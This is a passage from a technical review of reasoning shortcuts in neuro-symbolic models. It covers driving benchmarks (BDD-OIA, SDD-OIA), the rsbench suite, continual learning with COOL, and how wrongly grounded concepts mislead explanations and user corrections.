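These rules leave a great deal of room for shortcuts. By the researchers' count, 7 concept combinations lead to "move forward", 280 lead to "stop" and one leads to neither. For each turn, 7 combinations allow it and 57 don't. If the extractor can produce any map within each group of concepts and the data cover every combination, the number of maps with perfect labels is

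7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ × (7⁷ × 57⁵⁷)²,

which is about 10⁹⁰³. Most of these maps are absurd, and no network would learn them. But the number does show how little four yes-or-no answers say about 21 concepts.

It is also doubtful whether the counting theory applies to real frames. Bortolotti and colleagues say their counting program can handle every task in their benchmark suite except BDD-OIA, which doesn't meet the technical assumptions.

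### The 2023 experiment on real frames

Marconato and colleagues used only DeepProbLog here, because it is the only one of the three architectures in their study that guarantees that the predicted actions obey the rules. An object detector, pretrained on a large set of everyday photographs and then on BDD-100K, first turned each frame into 2,048 numbers, and a small network learned to predict all 21 concepts from these numbers.

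They compared several versions of the model and two baselines. One version has an entropy penalty, which pushes the model to use its concepts more evenly. The "concepts only" baseline learned from the annotated concepts alone, after which the researchers froze it and applied the rules. The other baseline is a concept bottleneck model by Sawada and Nakamura, which learns the annotated concepts together with some unnamed ones of its own and computes the actions from both with a learned layer. The scores are F1 out of 100, averaged over the four actions or the 21 concepts and over ten runs:

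| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepProbLog, actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| with entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| with concept supervision | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| with both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concepts only, then rules | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Concept bottleneck | 70.8 | 62.1 |

A concept F1 of 39.4 should be compared with about 60 rather than with the scores near 100 that good digit models reach, because none of the models got much above 60 even with full concept supervision. The 40 points between 60 and 100 reflect how hard the frames are to read and how good the annotations are. Concept supervision could recover the 21 points between 39.4 and 60.5, so this gap is where to look for shortcuts.

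The spread between runs is also what one would expect if the action labels do not determine the concepts. Across ten DeepProbLog models trained on actions only, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.1 points for actions and 6.2 for concepts. With concept supervision, the deviation for concepts fell to 0.1 as well.

This happened even though the network was built on a detector that had learned to find objects in traffic. The detector's features probably contained a good deal of information about where the people and the cars were, but training on actions did little to make the network distinguish between them.

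### Many situations, one prediction

Marconato and colleagues drew confusion matrices on the training data, separately for the concepts behind each action, because an average F1 doesn't show what kind of mistakes a model makes. Each row is a true combination of concepts and each column is a predicted one, so a correct model would have all its entries on the diagonal.

For some of the actions, DeepProbLog trained on actions alone had matrices with a single filled column, meaning that it predicted the same combination for every true combination. For example, a model can predict "green light" for all seven combinations that allow the car to move forward, including those where the road is clear and there is no traffic light, without ever making a wrong prediction about moving forward. This is the collapse from the XOR example on a larger scale, and as with the collapsed digits, no new rule can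 recover the lost differences.

The entropy penalty raised both scores, but the researchers still found low-quality concepts. With concept supervision, the entries moved much closer to the diagonal, except for the left turn.

### Why annotations lowered the label score

Concept supervision raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the label score by about 3. Interference between the two training objectives may contribute to the drop, but it can't be the whole explanation. The "concepts only" baseline was included to test this. It never trained on actions, so there was no second objective to interfere, but it still had the lowest label score of all.

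A more likely cause is that a supervised model has less freedom. A network trained only on actions can use "green light" as a code for "the car may go" and activate it based on whatever in the image best predicts that answer, while a supervised network has to activate it based on the traffic light. When the supervised network misreads the light, the rule passes the mistake on to the action. The concept bottleneck model fits this explanation, since it scored well on both measures and its unnamed concepts give information a second route to the label. But this evidence is only suggestive, because the model also differs from DeepProbLog in other ways, including its learned output layer.

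Marconato and colleagues picked their learning rates by the label score on validation data, as most people would. Someone who chose between the finished models the same way would pick the one with the entropy penalty, at 72.1, over the one with concept supervision, even though the latter's concepts are 12 points better and so more suitable for reuse.

The left turn failed because the annotations used for concept supervision were often wrong. In many frames labeled as allowing a left turn, the annotators had marked the concepts that would justify the turn as absent. All versions of DeepProbLog learned to predict that these concepts were absent, so the rules did not support a left turn.

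The published concept counts partly fit this account. The three concepts that allow a left turn are marked 1,404 times in total, and the three that allow a right turn are marked 12,264 times. However, the same table lists 5,255 frames with a rider as the obstacle and only 233 with a car, which is hard to believe of ordinary traffic. Some names may be next to the wrong numbers. If the data files had the same mix-up, it could explain the bad annotations, but this is a guess, and neither paper that prints the table mentions the problem.

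### Poor concepts are not yet a failed reuse

In their 2023 experiment, Marconato and colleagues measured how poor the concepts were on the original task. They did not test reuse, since they changed neither the rules nor the source of the images. To illustrate reuse, they describe an ambulance that takes over a car's concepts but may cross red lights in an emergency. They did not test this case on these data.

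The average score over 21 concepts can't predict what the ambulance would do, because it doesn't show which concepts the model mixes up. The overview by Marconato and colleagues gives a simplified version of BDD-OIA with three concepts. With one shortcut, the model reports a pedestrian whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light. With another, it reports a red light in both cases. The two shortcuts can have the same average concept score, but an ambulance allowed to run red lights would stop needlessly at a red light with the first and drive towards a pedestrian with the second.

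In principle, one could build a test from BDD-OIA by applying new rules to its annotated concepts and using the results as the correct answers. Those answers would then contain the annotation errors, which would be severe for left turns. One also can't obtain more frames on demand with a particular combination of concepts, such as a pedestrian and a green light.

### The rsbench suite

Bortolotti and colleagues built rsbench partly to fill this gap. Most of its eight tasks come with a generator, a program that produces new data. Users set the rules and the permitted concept combinations in a settings file, and can keep some combinations out of training to use for testing.

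| Task | What the model judges | Shifted data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNAdd-Half, MNAdd-EvenOdd | sums of two handwritten digits | ready-made |
| MNMath | systems of equations with handwritten digits | users can generate it |
| MNLogic | logical formulas over handwritten 0s and 1s | users can generate it |
| Kand-Logic | patterns of coloured shapes | users can generate it |
| CLE4EVR | whether two objects in a 3D scene share shape and colour | users can generate it |
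| BDD-OIA | permitted actions in real traffic | none |
| SDD-OIA | permitted actions in simulated traffic | ready-made |

The suite also includes a program called countrss, which counts the label-perfect maps of a task before anyone trains a model. It expresses the condition that every training label must come out right as a logical formula, and a solver then counts the formula's solutions. In the published example with three bits, each predicted bit depends on a different true bit, so the counts are far smaller than in the unrestricted case. For parity with complete training data, countrss finds 24 maps, where the unrestricted formula gives 65,536. The bits can change places in 6 ways, and inverting none or two of them, which can be done in 4 ways, leaves the parity as it was. With a single training example the number rises to 192. (Bortolotti and colleagues call all of these shortcuts,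 but one of them is the identity.)

SDD-OIA is the only task for which the paper reports scores on shifted data. Kand-Logic and CLE4EVR, the other two tasks with images of objects, could have had such a test, but the paper reports no model scores for CLE4EVR and only scores on unshifted data for Kand-Logic. The Kand-Logic scores still show that a model can predict labels well while recognising concepts poorly. A model built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, reached a label F1 of 0.99 and a concept F1 of 0.32, about what guessing among three shapes or three colours would give.

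### How SDD-OIA scenes come about

SDD-OIA has the same four actions, the same 21 concepts and by default the same rules as BDD-OIA, but its images are 3D scenes of a crossroads rendered in Blender. The generator starts from the answer by sampling a set of permitted actions, with all sets equally likely. It then samples a combination of concepts that leads to these actions, and specific objects based on those concepts. Finally, it places the objects on a grid so that the car's camera can see them, and renders the image.

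This order has two advantages over real footage. First, every concept is visible in the image and every combination leads to exactly one answer, so the assumptions of the theory hold by construction. Second, the annotations can't be wrong in the way they were for left turns, because the concepts exist before the image does. However, the scenes are less realistic. The published version has 6,820 training scenes, 1,464 each for validation and testing, and 1,000 for the shifted test.

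The shifted test keeps the concepts but changes the rules. It adds a variable for an emergency. In an emergency, an alternative stopping rule replaces the original, so the vehicle may cross a red light, and the turning rules change in a similar way. (The printed formula attaches "no emergency" to both the original and the alternative rule, which must be a misprint.) This experiment implements the ambulance scenario and is the closest the driving work has come to testing the reuse of concepts under a new rule.

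### Scores under the emergency rule

Bortolotti and colleagues trained five kinds of model, ten runs each. DeepProbLog and the Logic Tensor Network use the fixed rules and had no concept annotations. The concept bottleneck model learns its own output layer and had about 700 examples annotated for nine safety-relevant concepts, including red lights and persons. The other two, an ordinary neural network and a small network on top of CLIP's image features, predict actions directly from images.

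| Model | Label F1, original rules | Concept F1, original rules | Label F1, emergency rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Network | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP features | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

All five models lost accuracy, with drops of 18 points for DeepProbLog, 10 for the Logic Tensor Network, 15 for the concept bottleneck, 46 for the neural network and 9 for CLIP. A model that always permits every action gets an F1 of 0.67 on an action allowed in half the scenes, and 0.50 on one allowed in a third. The paper doesn't report how often each action is allowed in the shifted test, but an F1 of 0.62 may not be much better than always permitting every action.

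DeepProbLog's result matches what the theory predicts. The model derives its actions from its concepts by exact rules, and in SDD-OIA the right concepts always give the right actions, so as long as it was given the new rules, any wrong action must come from a wrong concept. It also used only about one in seven of the concept combinations, so it had collapsed many different scenes into a few predictions, much as on BDD-OIA.

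The experiment can't separate the effect of shortcuts from that of ordinary recognition errors. There are no concept scores for the shifted scenes, so we can't tell whether the models recognized concepts as accurately there as in the earlier scenes. There was also no model with full concept supervision to show how much performance drops when the concepts are about as good as the network can make them. Only the difference from that drop could be attributed to shortcuts. The label F1 of 0.80 on the original task further complicates the attribution, since a shortcut in the strict sense gets every training label right.

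Concept scores don't correspond to losses across the five models either. The concept bottleneck had the best concepts but the worst shifted labels, and the reverse was true of CLIP. The table doesn't demonstrate a link between the two, but it is only weak evidence against one, because there are just five models and they differ in many respects.

### Models without fixed rules

CLIP's score of 0.81 might be due to its features, which come from a large pretrained network. The results don't support the other possible explanation, that models do better without fixed rules. The ordinary neural network has no fixed rules either, and it had the largest drop, though its scores varied a lot between runs (the standard deviation was 0.19 on the shifted test). The concept bottleneck model started low and fell to 0.45. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute its low starting point to an output layer too simple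 for the traffic rules.

Pretraining looks like a more promising explanation for CLIP's lead, but it isn't enough on its own. Unlike CLIP, the neural network was trained from scratch. However, DeepProbLog, the Logic Tensor Network and the concept bottleneck all used a ResNet-18 pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, and CLIP still did better. Nobody combined CLIP's features with the fixed rules on this task, which would have been the obvious comparison.

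A more basic problem with the comparison is that the paper does not say how the networks that go straight from image to actions received the emergency rule. DeepProbLog has a separate, replaceable set of rules, but these networks do not. If they kept answering by the old rules, their shifted score measures how often the old and new answers agree. CLIP's 0.81 would then mean that the answers agree in most cases, so a model could do well on this test by ignoring the emergency. That would make the test a mild one and DeepProbLog's 0.62 look worse.

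The low concept scores of the last two models also call for caution, because neither model predicts concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues extracted them with TCAV, a method that looks for a direction in the network's internal activity that separates images with a concept from images without it. They warn that TCAV can misreport concepts that no straight boundary separates. They tried it on eight layers and got a concept F1 between 0.43 and 0.45 each time, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the low scores, though the method still might.

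### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have improved the concepts on BDD-OIA. The diffusion model by van Krieken and colleagues predicted actions better than BEARS. Compared with DeepProbLog, it had better concepts, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Such calibration matters for mistakes like confusing pedestrians with red lights, the leading example of overconfidence in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*. The prototype method of *Right for the Right Reasons* more than doubled the concept F1 of its best baseline. BDD-OIA has no shifted test set, so both methods were tested only on the original task, and it is unclear how much of their improvement would remain under a new rule.

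*DriveQA* (2025) presents a collection of questions about traffic rules and signs, and reports that training a large multimodal model on it also improved the model's predictions of actions and explanations on BDD-OIA. This suggests that general knowledge of traffic rules helps with both. But the experiment doesn't show whether concepts can be reused, because a multimodal model, unlike a neuro-symbolic predictor, doesn't have to derive its actions from its concepts. It can give a correct action and a correct explanation without the one depending on the other.

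The clearest recent test of shifted inputs uses the generators of rsbench, though not for driving. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) studied vision-language models, which take an image and a text and answer in text. The models had to add handwritten numbers, find the parity of a row of bits, and check whether all shapes of the same kind had the same colour. The rules stayed fixed and came with every question, and only the number of objects changed. For parity, the images held three, five or seven digits.

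Chen and colleagues trained models on the images with the fewest objects. These models did well on such images but failed on images with more objects, so their high accuracy had not come from learning the rule. Two existing systems that separate perception from reasoning, but leave the reasoning to a language model or to code written by one, were reliable on only some tasks. The researchers' own method uses a vision-language model to name the objects, then applies the rules with a logical circuit that computes the answer exactly. This method held up best on the shifted images in all three tasks.

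This supports the basic design of a neuro-symbolic predictor, provided that the concepts are not learned from the labels. Chen and colleagues show the concept recogniser a few examples and ask what is in the image. They never train it on final answers, so training cannot reward a wrong concept. They say this simple method is enough when the concepts are supervised. However, digits and coloured shapes are easy to recognise, and it is not yet known whether a vision-language model would recognise 21 traffic concepts as reliably.

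The 2024 scores on SDD-OIA still seem to be the latest results for a change of traffic rules. Newer work on driving improves the concepts or the calibration, and newer tests of shifted data change the inputs of simpler tasks.

### From still frames to vehicles

The models in these experiments judge single frames and do not drive a real or simulated vehicle. They have no speed, no route and no memory of the previous frame, and their four actions don't specify how hard to brake or how far to turn. A wrong answer only lowers the score, whereas on a road it would change what the camera records next, and the system could then correct the error or make it worse.

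Research on driving systems outside the neuro-symbolic field shows that a good score on recorded scenes can be weak evidence of driving ability. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes AD-MLP, a planning model that did well on nuScenes, a benchmark that compares a planned path with the one a human driver took. A model could score well there without perceiving the traffic around it, because so much of the driving was straightforward. AD-MLP failed on Bench2Drive, where a simulated car has to get through 44 kinds of interactive situation and its decisions affect what happens next. These are ordinary shortcuts rather than wrongly grounded concepts, but the finding is relevant to BDD-OIA because its scores also come from recorded scenes.

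The training set-up limits the evidence too. DeepProbLog learned poor concepts because the researchers withheld the concept annotations. A company that builds a perception system for cars can annotate pedestrians and traffic lights directly, and BDD-100K already includes boxes around objects. The experiments apply most directly to developers who skip this step and rely on the traffic rules to teach the model the concepts, or who annotate only some concepts. These studies don't show how many such systems are on the road.

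A more informative experiment would train two versions of the same system, one on actions only and one with full concept supervision, and test both under changed traffic rules in a simulator like the one behind Bench2Drive. If the version trained on actions only caused more collisions, the difference would directly measure how much wrongly grounded concepts worsen driving.

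## Concepts carried through a sequence of tasks

The models described so far learned one task and then stopped. Systems in use often have to keep learning because new data arrive, the rules change, or there are new kinds of object to recognise. Continual learning studies models trained on one task after another. Its central problem is catastrophic forgetting. When a network adjusts its weights to a new task, it can overwrite what they encoded about older tasks, and its accuracy on those tasks drops. Retraining on all the tasks together would avoid this, but the old data may be too large to store or no longer available.

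*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) lists the usual countermeasures to forgetting. Rehearsal, also called replay, keeps a few old examples and mixes them into the new training data. Regularization penalizes changes to the network, and distillation penalizes outputs that differ from those of its earlier version. Some methods combine these ideas. A neuro-symbolic predictor seems to have an advantage because people supply its rules and training can't erase them, so only the concept extractor can forget.

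### Changing rules, fixed meanings

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes continual neurosymbolic learning as learning over time with evolving knowledge. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, which introduced the problem in 2023, notes that the tasks in a sequence often share concepts whose meaning does not change. Traffic rules and scenes can differ from one task to the next, but the concept of a red light stays the same. This makes it attractive to carry one extractor through the whole sequence.

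Let task k have the rules βₖ and its own support. A model has kept its accuracy on all tasks up to the current one if its concept map α satisfies

βₖ(α(g)) = βₖ(g) for every past or present task k and every g in the support of task k.

Forgetting in the usual sense means that this condition fails for an older task, and anyone who still has that task's test data can detect the failure by measuring label accuracy. A reasoning shortcut satisfies the condition with a map other than the identity, so label accuracy can't reveal it.

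The condition also limits what replaying old labels can do. Marconato and colleagues explain in their overview that training on several tasks together amounts to training on one task that combines all their rules. A model that remembers every old label perfectly has therefore ruled out exactly the maps that joint training would rule out. If the combined tasks still allow a shortcut, better memory for labels won't remove it.

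In a sequence of tasks, the extractor keeps learning, whereas in the task reuse in earlier sections it stayed frozen and only the rules changed. A new task can therefore correct a wrong concept, leave it unchanged, or spoil one that was right.

### Four colours, two concepts

The 2023 paper illustrates the last possibility with colours. A model first learns to recognise grey and red correctly. The next task contains green and blue objects. The model can still answer both tasks correctly if it maps all four colours onto the two concepts it already has, for example by classifying green objects as grey and blue objects as red.

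To see how this works, suppose each image shows two objects and the rule asks whether they have the same colour. The first task only pairs grey and red objects with each other, and the second does the same with green and blue. The extractor looks at each object separately and has four colour names to choose from. In the second task, the labels require only that green and blue objects get different names. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to do this. If grey and red keep their correct names, the 12 maps fare as follows on the four pairs that mix an old colour with a new one:

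| Names for green and blue | Number of maps | Mixed pairs answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both correct | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped with each other | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| One of them named grey or red | 8 | 3 of 4 |
| Both of them named grey or red | 2 | 2 of 4 |

All 12 maps give the correct label for every example in both tasks. Ten of them merge at least one new colour with an old one, and these fail when an image contains both of the merged colours. If green objects count as grey, for example, the model will answer that a grey cube and a green cube have the same colour. The map that swaps green and blue passes this test but can fail under a rule that refers to either colour by name, such as "is there a green object?"

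Training may somewhat favour merging. After the first task, the network's outputs for grey and red already respond to differences in colour, while nothing has yet required its outputs for "green" and "blue" to become active. Reusing the grey and red outputs could therefore be the smaller adjustment. This is a conjecture about training, though, and the count doesn't depend on it.

The example assumes that the model named grey and red correctly at the start. The labels can't ensure this, because swapping the two names would satisfy the same-colour rule equally well. Without that assumption, 12 × 12 = 144 maps give perfect labels on both tasks. Of these, 24 give the four colours four different names and so also label the mixed pairs correctly, but only one of the 24 is the identity.

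### A stop sign joins a faulty red light

In the colour example, a new concept merges with one that was sound. The overview also gives a driving example in which the old concept was already wrong. A model confuses pedestrians with red lights, which is harmless as long as the car must stop for both. Developers then fine-tune the model on a task that adds the concept "stop sign" and the rule that the car must stop at a stop sign. The extractor may learn to equate stop signs with red lights, attaching the new concept to one whose meaning is already corrupted.

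The new task does not discourage a model from using one concept for pedestrians, red lights and stop signs. The car has to stop for any of them, so the model still gives the right answer every time. The new rule also allows far more maps that give perfect labels than the old one, which had two concepts and allowed 27. With three concepts, seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop", so there are 7⁷ = 823,543 such maps, assuming an unrestricted extractor and data that cover every combination.

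The developers would probably think the update had gone well, because the car stops at stop signs and still stops for everything it stopped for before. The problem would appear when a later rule treats stop signs, red lights and pedestrians differently. Suppose the next version lets the car drive on from a stop sign once it has stopped and the way is clear. If "stop sign" has come to mean the same as the faulty "red light", the car might apply the same rule to an ordinary red light, or to a pedestrian it has not recognised as one.

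A new task can also help a model separate concepts it has confused. If the second task had contained the emergency rule for ambulances, the confused model would have made errors during training, and correcting them would have pushed it to separate the two concepts. The order of tasks therefore matters, because a rule that separates two concepts helps more before the system is in use than years later, when other concepts have been built on the mistake.

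### Good memories, poor concepts

*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* introduces three benchmarks, two of which allow shortcuts. In CLE4EVR, the model has to compare the shapes and colours of the two 3D objects in each computer-generated image. The images are divided into five tasks. MNAdd-Shortcut has two tasks, first the four sums of even digits and then the sums of odd digits. In both benchmarks, the finished model was tested on the past tasks and on combinations that had not occurred in any of them.

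Models without concept supervision still predicted labels well on past tasks, so by the standards of continual learning they had forgotten little. But on unseen combinations, they were right only about 25% of the time on CLE4EVR and about 10% on MNAdd-Shortcut.

The figure for MNAdd-Shortcut is close to the 9.5% expected under most of the digit shortcuts. A similar but much rougher estimate is possible for CLE4EVR. If five tasks each introduce two new colours and a model uses only two colour names, each name covers five colours. Of the 40 pairs that combine colours from different tasks, 20 share a name, so the model wrongly treats half of the pairs as equal. If the same happens with shapes and an answer must be right about both colour and shape, about a quarter of the answers are right. But random guessing among four possible answers would also score 25%, so the match between the estimate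 and the CLE4EVR figure does not show that the models had merged their concepts in this way.

Replaying old labels did not help much, because several readings of the even digits give the same sums. Suppose the model reads all the digits correctly after the first task. During the second task it sees only odd digits, and because the same weights serve all digits, its reading of the even ones begins to shift. Replaying some of the old sums then produces errors that push the network back towards readings that give the right totals. But there are six such readings, and five of them are wrong for every even digit. For example, an image pair labelled "6" can be read as 5 + 1 or as 0 + 6, so the replayed label can't steer the network back to the reading it had before.

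Concept supervision alone did not solve the problem either. When the researchers annotated concepts but did not replay them, training on the next task overwrote what the model had learned from the annotations. An annotation affects the network only while it is part of the training data. After that, the network can forget an annotated concept as easily as anything else it has learned, and it may do so without losing any label accuracy.

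### COOL, or replaying the concepts

The remedy in the 2023 paper, COOL (short for "concept-level continual learning"), combines a few annotated concepts with replay of the model's own concept predictions. The developers keep a small memory of old images, together with the probabilities that the extractor gave to each concept at the time. While the model learns a new task, it pays a penalty if its concept predictions for these images drift away from the stored ones. In simplified form, the loss is

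L = L_label + λ · L_concept + μ · average over x in M of D(p_old(C | x), p_new(C | x)).

L_label is the ordinary loss on the new task's labels, computed through that task's rules. L_concept measures the errors on the examples with annotated concepts. M is the memory, and p_old(C | x) and p_new(C | x) are the stored and current concept probabilities for the image x. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero if they are the same. The numbers λ and μ weight the second and third terms.

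In the colour task, the last term penalises a change in the concepts that label replay misses. Suppose a stored image shows a grey object and a red one. The old extractor gave the first object a probability of 1 for grey, and the second 0.9 for red and 0.1 for blue. After some training on the new task, the probabilities of red and blue have swapped. The model still predicts "different colours" with probability 1, so replaying the label produces no error. But the divergence between the old and new concept predictions is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76, and the penalty pulls the extractor back towards red.

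Replaying concepts also protects the labels. In a system like DeepProbLog, the rules compute the label probabilities from the concept probabilities, and by the data processing inequality this step can't increase the divergence between two distributions. If the concept probabilities for an image barely change, the label probabilities barely change either, whether under the old rules, the new ones or any written later. But the labels can stay the same while the concepts change, as the example of the grey and red objects shows. The guarantee covers only the images in the memory. Protection for other images depends on the network treating them like the stored ones.

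Neither half of COOL is enough without the other. Applied to the colour sequence, the options compare like this:

| Method | Grey and red after the second task | Green and blue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay of old labels | distinct from each other, names uncertain | distinct from each other, names uncertain |
| Annotated concepts in both tasks, no replay | may have been overwritten | correct |
| Replay of concepts, no annotations | as they were, right or wrong | distinct from each other, names uncertain |
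| Annotated concepts in both tasks and replay of concepts | correct | correct |

The third row shows the main risk of the method. The penalty preserves whatever concepts the extractor learned before, so if the first task ended with a shortcut, replay will preserve that too. In the driving example, the extractor would keep confusing pedestrians and red lights, and the penalty would make it harder for a later task to correct the confusion. The annotations therefore have to come early, before there are wrong concepts in the memory.

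On the two benchmarks with shortcuts, COOL raised accuracy on unseen combinations by about 40 to 60 percentage points with only 1% of the examples annotated, or roughly 12 to 30 per task. In the later MNIST-EvenOdd experiment, by contrast, annotating only the digits 4 and 9 barely helped DeepProbLog, even though it should have been enough in theory. The difference may arise because a small random sample includes most of the digits in a task, so the network gets direct evidence about them and does not have to infer them through the equations.

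The effort required would probably be greater outside the benchmarks, where each task has only a few concept values and all of them are common. Traffic data include rare concepts. If a concept appears in one frame out of a hundred, a random sample of 30 frames has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of missing it. Developers would have to look for rare concepts deliberately or annotate many more frames. They would also have to keep old images, which data owners may not allow.

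### A sequence in which the labels are enough

The third benchmark, MNAdd-Seq, also spreads digit addition over a sequence of tasks, but it has no shortcuts. Here the rules alone helped the models considerably.

The rule is the same as in MNAdd-Shortcut, so the explanation lies in the digit pairs. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) uses addition with all digit combinations as its reference task because it is provably free of shortcuts. When all the data are available together, the pairs of equal digits determine how each digit must be read. A sequence of tasks could still be ambiguous at each step, but with sums it doesn't have to be. Suppose one task contains all pairs that add up to 6 or 7, and the network reads each digit separately. Since 3 + 3 = 6, it must read 3 correctly. Then 3 + 4 = 7 fixes the 4, 4 + 2 = 6 fixes the 2,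 2 + 5 = 7 fixes the 5, and the chain continues through 1, 6 and 0 to 7. Any two neighbouring sums fix all the digits that occur in them in the same way.

The digits also recur across tasks. A 4 can be part of any sum from 4 to 13, so a model that works through the sums in rising order trains on it repeatedly. An ordinary network benefits less from this repetition, because it learns an answer such as "5" directly and may not see that answer again once the task is over. In a neuro-symbolic model, each new sum trains the same ten concepts, and the model can't lose the rule for adding them.

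Some digits stop appearing in later tasks. For example, a 0 can't be part of a sum above 9, so the network may forget its concept. Replaying old labels is a sound remedy in this benchmark, because a pair labeled 0 can only be 0 + 0, and a network that gets this label right also has the right concept. Whether a developer can rely on label replay depends on whether the old labels identify the concepts, and removing certain pairs from the data can change this.

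*LTLZinc* (2025), a later framework for building benchmarks in continual learning and temporal reasoning, supports this point. It gives the data distribution as much importance as the rules, and notes that a different way of sampling digit pairs makes shortcuts much more likely. The rules of a sequence are therefore not enough to tell whether it is safe from shortcuts.

### Has later work changed the picture?

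Later publications repeat the finding more often than they test it. The overview says that neuro-symbolic predictors struggle in continual learning precisely because of shortcuts, and *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* adds that explicit rehearsal of concepts is necessary. Both rely on the 2023 experiments. No one seems to have independently repeated the work on COOL or tested it on real images such as traffic scenes. The mechanism needs no further experiments, since anyone can check the maps by hand. The size of the gains does need further testing, because it has been measured in only one set of experiments, on small, artificial tasks.

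The *LTLZinc* experiments are relevant to the more general claim that rules help. When models had to judge whether a sequence of images obeyed a temporal rule, systems with a symbolic part did much better overall than purely neural ones, though they were harder to train and some runs failed to converge. But these tasks test reasoning about time within one sequence, so they don't show what happens to concepts when one training task follows another.

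Other researchers have studied continual learning without fixed rules. In *Learning New Concepts, Remembering the Old*, Lai (2024) examined concept bottleneck models when each task brings new concepts as well as new classes. Lai reports that the proposed method, CONCIL, retained both much better than earlier methods. It addresses the problem of keeping old concepts as new ones are added, which the stop-sign example also raises. Learning the right concepts from labels alone is a different problem. *Hybrid Learners Do Not Forget* (2025) proposes a brain-inspired neuro-symbolic approach, and *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) extends the concern about shortcuts to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

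The most useful recent addition may be a better way to measure forgetting. *Lost or Hidden?* criticises equating forgetting with a fall in task accuracy, and instead examines the internal activity of ordinary image classifiers. It uses sparse autoencoders to break this activity down into separate features, which it treats as stand-ins for concepts. After each new task, it sorts the features into those the network has retained, those it has recovered after they seemed deleted, those it still holds in a form that a simple decoder can read, and those it has lost. Training strategies differed in how much of this fine-grained knowledge they preserved.

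The classifiers in that study had no logical rules, and the features have no agreed names, so the results can't confirm or refute those for COOL. The distinction between hidden and lost concepts would still be valuable for neuro-symbolic models. When an extractor labels both grey and green objects as "grey", its inner layers may still respond differently to the two colours, and a few annotations could then be enough to separate them again. If the inner layers no longer distinguish the colours either, the network has to relearn the difference, which requires images from tasks whose data the developers may no longer have.

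## Explanations and formal checks built on wrong concepts

People use a model's concepts even when they don't plan to retrain it or give it new rules. Passengers and auditors read the concepts as reasons for a decision, and engineers refer to them in safety requirements. All of them rely on the concepts' names, so a shortcut can mislead them even on the original task, where the model gets every label right.

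### Faithful to the model, false about the street

In their overview, Marconato and colleagues describe a driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights. When a pedestrian is in front of the car, the model correctly predicts "stop" but gives a red light as the reason. This explanation is faithful to the model's computation, because the output named "red light" was active, the rules turned it into "stop", and without it the answer would have been "go". But there is no red light on the street, so the explanation is wrong about the scene.

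Neuro-symbolic predictors are attractive partly because their explanations are expected to be faithful. Explanations of ordinary networks usually come from a separate method and can misdescribe what the network does. In DeepProbLog the label follows from the concepts, so a list of the active concepts shows what the answer was actually based on. (The Semantic Loss is an exception, because it doesn't use the rules after training.) Like rule compliance, though, this faithfulness covers only the step from concepts to label.

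Marconato and colleagues note that users can also apply explanation techniques that trace a prediction back to the concepts behind it. Here such a technique would only point to "red light" again, which would not reveal the error. If it also highlighted the part of the image that activated "red light", it should mark the pedestrian, and an attentive reader would notice the mismatch.

### Reading the log

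Suppose the model reports a red light whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian. An auditor reviews 100 stops, of which 60 involved only a red light, 30 only a pedestrian, and 10 both. The logged reason for all 100 is "red light".

If the auditor checks whether each stop follows from the recorded concepts and the traffic rules, all 100 stops pass. She might also conclude that the car met no pedestrians during the test, although it met 40. To find these pedestrians and the 30 stops made without a red light, she would have to compare the recorded concepts with the images.

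The same log can lead a crash investigator to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the car brakes for a pedestrian at a green light and another car hits it from behind. The log lists a red light, but the city's records show that the light was green. The investigator concludes that the car braked for no reason, although it had to stop for the pedestrian.

The manufacturer might then add a rule that the car should ignore a red light if the traffic signal transmits "green" by radio. This would be a sensible fix for a camera that sometimes detects red lights that aren't there. But in this model, the red-light concept is the only one that makes the car stop for pedestrians, so with the new rule the car drives at people who cross at a green light. An anonymous reviewer for the Neurosymbolic AI Journal raised the general concern that when people adjust a system through explanations, the knowledge they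 supply may not have the intended effect if the system has learned a shortcut.

### A true correction that causes a wrong action

Many concept-based models also let users correct individual predicted concepts, and then recompute the label from the new values. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the intended use with a photograph of a bird. The model misses the bird's striped chest and predicts the wrong species. When the user switches "striped chest" on, the model predicts the right one.

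With a shortcut, a correction can have the opposite effect. Here is what happens when a user corrects the driving model's concepts one at a time:

| Stage | Red light | Pedestrian | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual scene | no | yes | stop |
| Model's prediction | yes | no | stop |
| User switches off "red light" | no | no | go |
| User also switches on "pedestrian" | no | yes | stop |

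When the user switches off the mistaken "red light", the concepts become more accurate, since only the missing "pedestrian" is still wrong. But the car now drives at the pedestrian, because the mistaken "red light" was the only concept making it stop.

In the digit models from MNIST-EvenOdd, correcting one misread digit can turn a right answer into a wrong one. One shortcut raises 0, 2 and 4 by one and lowers 6 and 8 by one. A model with this shortcut reads 0 + 6 as 1 + 5 and gets the sum right. If the user changes the 1 to the correct 0, the model computes 0 + 5 = 5. All eight possible single-digit corrections in the four even training sums have this effect.

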